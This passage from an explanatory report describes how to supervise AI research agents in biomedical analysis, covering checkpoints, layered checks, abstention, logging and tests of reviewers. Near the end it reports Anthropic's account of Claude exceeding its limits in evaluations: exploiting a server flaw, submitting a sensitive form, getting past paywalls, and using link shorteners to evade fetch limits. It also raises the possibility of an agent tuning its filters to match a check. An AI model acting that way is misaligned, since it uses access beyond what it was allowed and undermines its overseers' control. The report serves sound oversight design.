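
If the company publishes its colitis analysis, journal policies apply even though the work was exploratory. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has advised since 2023 that chatbots should not be listed as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also advises journals to have authors who used AI disclose this in both the cover letter and the paper.

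According to Ahn, newer publisher policies distinguish routine copy-editing from more substantial uses of AI. Ahn argues that when a study uses a research agent, readers need to know which model and tools the authors used, which data the agent accessed, what code it wrote, which intermediate results the authors kept and how people checked the work. These details matter much more than a statement that the authors used AI. In the eye-disease study, readers would have learned of the 184 missing eyes from the code but not from a general disclosure.

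Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that even agents capable of independent research should not be authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock also rejects calling them "scientists". In Pennock's view, the people who use an agent have a duty to oversee it carefully, disclose its contribution accurately, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

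Scientists may be unable to check everything for which they are accountable, such as all the code from a Kosmos run. This is not a decisive objection to human authorship, because senior scientists already answer for colleagues' work that they have not checked line by line. But an agent, unlike a colleague, cannot share the responsibility. If nobody on the team can explain an important step in the analysis, naming a responsible author gives readers someone to question but does not make the result more reliable.

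The duty to oversee an agent carefully depends on whether people can check its work in practice. Pennock leaves the obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate agents to future research.

### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should describe so that readers can judge the study. An international group of experts published DECIDE-AI in 2022 for early studies of AI decision support in real clinical settings. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of clinical trials in which AI is part of the treatment or care being tested, and CONSORT-AI covers the results of those trials.

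The colitis agent's analysis was exploratory, so DECIDE-AI would apply only later, if a hospital ran a small study in which doctors used the resulting software with patients. The researchers would report errors and malfunctions, how easily doctors could use the software, and how often and why they departed from its recommendations.

This information is more useful for judging oversight than knowing that an override button exists. But if doctors accepted 98% of the recommendations, the software might have been excellent or the doctors might have stopped checking. To tell which, the researchers would also need to report how often doctors accepted recommendations that turned out to be wrong. DECIDE-AI can make such results easier to find, but it sets no minimum standard for the software or for the people who review its advice.

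## How to build agents into a supervised workflow

An agent can support a decision without making it if the harness limits the agent's actions and stops it at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a person or an independent program compares the agent's work with a record that the agent did not produce. Several research systems include such checkpoints, but their developers have mostly tested whether the software runs or whether its answers improve. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors get through a complete workflow of this kind.

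### Grading by permitted action

Ahn argues that the more an agent can do, the more evidence and oversight it needs. A laboratory agent that suggests the next experiment needs less of both than one that can buy reagents, run equipment or release results, even if they use the same model. The five grades below apply this principle, and their requirements draw on Ahn and *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026).

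| Permitted action | Example | Evidence before use | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | Summarise papers about a colitis drug | Checks that the citations support the claims | The reader checks important sources |
| Calculate | Work out a kidney score | Tests of whether it picks the right calculator and enters the right values | The user confirms the inputs |
| Analyse data | Compare two drugs in hospital records | Results on datasets with known answers, a list of known failures and a local trial | An analyst approves the plan and the result |
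| Change a protocol | Alter the sampling times in an experiment | Tests of the whole workflow, including how often its proposals are harmful | A named person approves each change before it takes effect |
| Act on patients or equipment | Order a drug or run a laboratory robot | Studies in real use and safety limits that the agent cannot override | A clinician or laboratory head authorises each action |

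The harness has to enforce these limits. An instruction not to edit patient records is weaker than a login that cannot edit them.

Corpas and colleagues sort analyses into tiers by their consequences. For exploratory work, they ask for tests with empty and malformed files and for a researcher to review all the output. Publishable work also needs measured performance on public reference data, and patient care needs validation at several independent sites. They assessed four genomics agents using only published evidence, and all four were still in the exploratory tier.

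An agent's permissions and the consequences of its work can call for different oversight requirements. An agent that only reads hospital records cannot harm a patient directly, but a guideline based on its analysis could affect thousands of people. In that case, the stricter requirements should apply.

### A cohort analysis from question to report

Suppose a guideline panel wants to know whether drug A or drug B leads to fewer hospital admissions in the first year of treatment for ulcerative colitis. A hospital group has suitable records, and an agent with read-only access analyzes them, stopping at five checkpoints.

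| Checkpoint | Who or what checks | Against which record | What stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A clinician and a statistician | The panel's question and the description of the data | A definition or exclusion rule that leaves room for choice |
| Database results | A program | The number of matches in the database, and a few entries that should be among them | Missing entries |
| Included patients | The hospital's data manager | A separate count after each exclusion rule | Any difference, even of one patient |
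| Main result | A statistician with separately written code | The approved plan and the original data | A difference larger than rounding |
| Report | A program for the numbers, the statistician for the claims | The code, output files and log | A number without a source, or a claim that the analysis does not support |

The plan needs the closest human attention, because the later checkpoints mostly test whether the agent followed it. For example, if doctors tend to give drug A to sicker patients and the plan doesn't adjust for this, drug A will look worse than it is. Independent code that follows the same plan will reproduce that bias. The clinician has to know how doctors choose between the drugs, and the statistician has to specify how the analysis will adjust for it.

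Corpas and colleagues propose registering the plan as an exact sequence of tools and settings before the data are available. Software could then list every difference between the registered steps and the ones the agent ran. The list would expose an agent that tried a dozen versions of the analysis and reported the most striking one.

After approval, the agent looks up the product codes for both drugs in a drug dictionary. Suppose 64 products match, but the wrapper returns only 50. Patients who took only the other 14 would be left out of the study without an error message. The list has to be checked for missing products before the patient count, because a data manager who repeated the count with the agent's incomplete list would get the same wrong total.

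The count can catch the kind of boundary error that dropped 184 eyes from the eye-disease study. If the plan requires at least 90 days of earlier records but the agent's code requires more than 90, the data manager might count 3,940 patients and the agent 3,912. Comparing the counts after each rule can also reveal errors that cancel out in the total.

The agent should not see the data manager's count of 3,940, because it could adjust its filters until it reached that number with the wrong patients. A person should find out why the two counts differ and record the cause before the work resumes.

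For the main result, the statistician writes code from the plan without looking at the agent's code. Running the agent again could repeat the same mistake, though it would be cheaper. If the agent reports a hazard ratio of 0.82 and the statistician gets 0.88, either could be wrong, so they have to trace the difference to a line of code or a rule in the plan.

A program can then match every number in the draft report to an output file. This check would miss a correct number attached to the wrong drug, so the statistician still has to read the claims and check that the data support them. For example, hospital records might show that fewer patients on drug A were admitted without establishing that drug A prevented admissions. The panel then weighs the finding alongside clinical trials and makes the recommendation itself.

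### What layered checks add

Suppose a research unit uses an agent for 200 analyses a year and 10% of them contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 20 errors finds 12 and lets eight pass. If an independent check catches half of those eight, four remain. In general,

$$\text{errors left} = N e\,(1-d_1)(1-d_2),$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses, $e$ is the error rate and $d_1$ is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The last term, $d_2$, is the share of the reviewer's missed errors that the independent check catches.

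$d_2$ is easy to overestimate. Suppose the data manager's patient count, used alone, would catch ten of the 20 errors. The number left after both checks depends on how many of those ten the other check also catches.

| Caught by the reviewer | Caught by the count | Caught by both | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Checks that use different evidence are usually more useful than a second reading of the same report, because two readers will probably miss many of the same errors, such as patients dropped by a line of code. A count from the original records could reveal the missing patients, though it would not reveal an unsuitable statistical test.

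The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of errors when nobody knows it. If the reviewer finds $n_1$ errors, the count finds $n_2$ and both find $m$, the estimate is

$$\hat{E} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one check finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors, of which the two checks found 16. This formula assumes that the checks miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the estimate is too low and the workflow looks safer than it is. For example, if there are really 20 errors but all 10 found by the second check are among the first check's 12, the formula gives a total of 12, so no errors seem to remain when there are eight.

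### When review costs more than it saves

Let $h$ be the hours a person would need to do an analysis without the agent, $s$ the hours needed to set the agent up and $r$ the hours of review. If people have to redo a share $q$ of the analyses by hand, the time saved per analysis is

$$h(1-q) - s - r.$$

Suppose an analysis takes ten hours by hand, while setting up the agent takes one hour and reviewing its work takes four. The reviewer rejects the 12 faulty analyses described above and, by mistake, nine of the 180 sound ones, so people redo 21 of the 200 analyses by hand. The agent then saves about four hours per analysis, or 790 hours across all 200. If a statistician also spends five hours recalculating each result, the workflow takes about an hour longer per analysis than working by hand.

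The unit could recalculate only the results that matter most. If 20 of the analyses inform treatment guidelines, checking those would take 100 hours, and the unit would still save 690 hours. The extra check may be worth doing even where it cancels the saving, because a guideline analysis done by hand might need independent recalculation too. A fair comparison applies the same standard of checking to agent and manual analyses.

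Corpas and colleagues expect checking to become the main constraint in genomics, because agents can produce results faster than people can review them. They also point out that agents help novices run analyses but not judge them. Experienced staff, who are usually the hardest to spare, therefore have to do the reviewing.

FARS, an agent system for AI research, wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, according to Pal and Mueller (2026) in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*. A person who spent two and a half hours on each would need more than ten working weeks to read them.

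Pal and Mueller's tool, AIMC, helps people choose which papers to inspect first. It maps the papers by topic, groups the criticisms from automated reviews and plots each paper's review score against its novelty. In a case study of 103 FARS papers, those with low scores more often had weak comparisons with existing methods and insufficient statistical checks. The case study did not test whether people find more errors with the tool.

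AIMC does not validate claims, and its scores come from an AI reviewer, so a paper with a silent failure could get a good score and never reach a person. Anyone who sorts reports this way should also review a random sample of those the tool ranks as low priority, to find out what it misses.

### Systems that stop, check or abstain

Making a tool stop when its input is unusable can prevent some failures. Corpas and colleagues describe a tool in the ClawBio library that recommends drug doses from a patient's genes. When a user gave it an empty file, it returned "all-normal" results and doses for 51 drugs. Corpas and colleagues retested the current version with empty and malformed files, and it stopped with an error message each time.

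*Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for biomedical analysis that applies this idea more widely. In PoSyMed, a language model suggests tools and settings, while ordinary software controls what runs. Each tool has a formal description of the inputs it needs. If a mandatory entry is missing, the agent asks a specific question and halts until the user answers. The platform also blocks a connection between two steps if the output of one does not fit the input of the next.

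In an evaluation by Süwer and colleagues, all 20 tools and ten workflows ran as intended. The researchers also tested four language models on 120 questions, with another model as judge and some manual correction. The answers scored consistently high, but the models often skipped expected steps, such as fetching or analysing data. The researchers consider many of these omissions reasonable shortcuts. In a supervised workflow, however, a skipped step is a problem even if the answer is right, because the log then lacks the evidence for that answer.

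The PoSyMed paper does not compare the system with others or measure how many scientific errors it prevents. PoSyMed halts when a value is missing, but this does not catch incorrect values, and the agent can fill in some settings itself.

*PRAXIS* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds checks against databases and past experience. Ma, Song and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write example research records from memory, then used code to look up the identifiers in public databases. The code found errors in 13 of 30 drug records, often because the identifier belonged to a different form of the compound. It also found errors in 3 of 10 records on protein structures from electron microscopy, but in none of the 30 on proteins, gene editing and gene activity.

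Ma and colleagues report that searching by drug name repaired all 13 drug records, although a spot-check sent one of them to a person. Two of the errors were invalid identifiers for papers, and it is unclear how the search fixed these, because the listed repairs changed only chemical structures and compound numbers. Still, this type of check is strong because the answer comes from a database instead of another model. However, it cannot detect a valid identifier that is the wrong one for the study.

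PRAXIS also keeps a memory of rules, tested procedures and reviewed examples of earlier work, including failed approaches. A review step sends back any plan that conflicts with this memory. Ma and colleagues tested the memory on 55 new tasks and counted unsafe (scientifically unsuitable) recommendations, such as relying on a single program to predict how well a drug binds.

| Memory available to the agent | Unsafe recommendations (of 55) |
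|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Past cases | 30 |
| Past cases and failed approaches | 20 |
| Full PRAXIS | 12 |

The drop from 58% to 22% is too large to be chance, but the separate effect of adding failed approaches could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.064$). A program scored the plans by searching for set words and phrases. This avoids the bias of an AI judge, but a plan could pass because it repeated a warning from the memory. More than a fifth of the plans were still unsafe, so a person would have to approve the plans.

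In a separate gene-editing test, PRAXIS correctly required laboratory validation in all four cases, but a rule that always required it would have scored just as well.

Medea, an agent for finding drug targets, can decline to answer when the evidence is insufficient. It checks whether the data suit the plan, checks the code before and after running it, and has three language models debate the final answer. Many of these steps use a language model as the judge, so they have the same weaknesses as other forms of self-critique. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Medea* that models on the panel may make the same mistakes as each other.

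Two measures are needed to judge abstention:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{accuracy when answering} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{questions answered}}.$$

An agent can improve its accuracy by answering only easy questions, but its coverage then falls. In one test of the Medea agent, systems had to choose the best drug target from five genes for a given disease and cell type. GPT-4o alone abstained on 1.8% of questions and answered 69.2% incorrectly, averaged over five diseases. A version of Medea that used only published papers abstained on 77.6%. The full Medea system was generally the most accurate.

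Sui and colleagues ran 5,679 analyses across three kinds of task, which makes Medea the most extensively tested of these systems. Its accuracy was still low on some questions. For one type of liver cell in a childhood cancer, it was right 13.6% of the time, compared with 7.0% for GPT-4o and 20% for random guessing. The tests also do not show whether scientists make better decisions when Medea abstains. A user who needs an answer might ask another model instead.

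### Logs, fixed versions and network access

Most checkpoints depend on a reliable log. The harness should record the prompts, model version, code, database responses, failed runs and human approvals somewhere the agent cannot edit. Published systems often omit some of these records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems, mostly for AI research. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

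Corpas and colleagues want agents to have a replay mode that follows the logged decisions exactly. A replay shows how the agent reached its result, including any mistakes, but not whether it would make the same decisions again. To test that, a laboratory needs to run the task afresh several times.

Fixed versions make both easier to interpret. In PoSyMed, nobody can alter a tool version after publication, and the language model runs on the team's own server. A laboratory that uses a commercial model has less control, because the provider may change or withdraw the model. Whenever the model, a wrapper or a database changes, the laboratory should repeat its tests before using the agent again.

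Restrictions on network access limit the harm an agent can do between checkpoints. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
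- using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Although these were not biomedical analyses, a research agent could also encounter a database that charges a fee or a form that requests patient data. The agent in the colitis study needs only the hospital records and the drug dictionary, so the network should block everything else. The network should also check each link's final address, which a shortened link can hide, and prevent the agent from submitting forms. A blocked request should return a clear error, or the agent may mistake it for an empty result.

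### Silent trials

Before relying on an agent, a laboratory can run it on current work and record the output without using it. Ahn recommends such silent trials for clinical agents, along with studies in ordinary workflows and trials that measure the effect on patients. The hospital group's analysts could do their next 30 cohort analyses as usual while the agent repeats them, and the group could then investigate every difference between the two sets of results.

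Good results elsewhere may not carry over to local data. Corpas and colleagues warn that current agents can, without telling the user, apply a tool to data unlike the data used to validate it. For example, a genetic risk score based mainly on people of European ancestry may be inaccurate for other patients. The trial should therefore report errors separately for each patient group.

Small trials can rule out only high error rates. If an agent makes no serious errors in $n$ independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true serious-error rate is about $3/n$. Thirty analyses without a serious error are compatible with a rate of about 10%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 such analyses.

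A silent trial also cannot reveal automation bias, because nobody sees the output. The laboratory has to test its reviewers for this bias separately before it lets the agent's work influence decisions.

### When approval becomes routine

Checkpoints could turn into routine approval. After approving a hundred sound plans, a statistician may approve the next one without reading it, and that approval will look the same in the log as one given after careful review. Adding reviewers could make this worse if each assumes the others are checking carefully.

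The best way to evaluate reviewers is to measure how many errors they catch. A coordinator could plant errors in copies of finished analyses, such as a reversed label, a missing database field or an exclusion rule that drops patients on the boundary. The coordinator would list the altered copies, mix them with ordinary work and remove them before anyone used the results. The test should also include sound analyses, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

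If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their measured detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. A unit that does 200 analyses a year and plants one error for every ten analyses would have only 20 results after the first year. Catching 12 of those 20 would be enough to show that its reviewers are not catching 90% of errors, but 20 results are too few to compare individual reviewers.

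If reviewers catch too few of the planted errors, the unit should change the workflow. It could give each reviewer fewer analyses, replace a reading of the report with an independent count, or limit what the agent may do. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones, so the coordinator should add to the planted set any mistakes the unit discovers after approval. Otherwise, reviewers may become good at finding planted errors while still missing the ones agents actually make.
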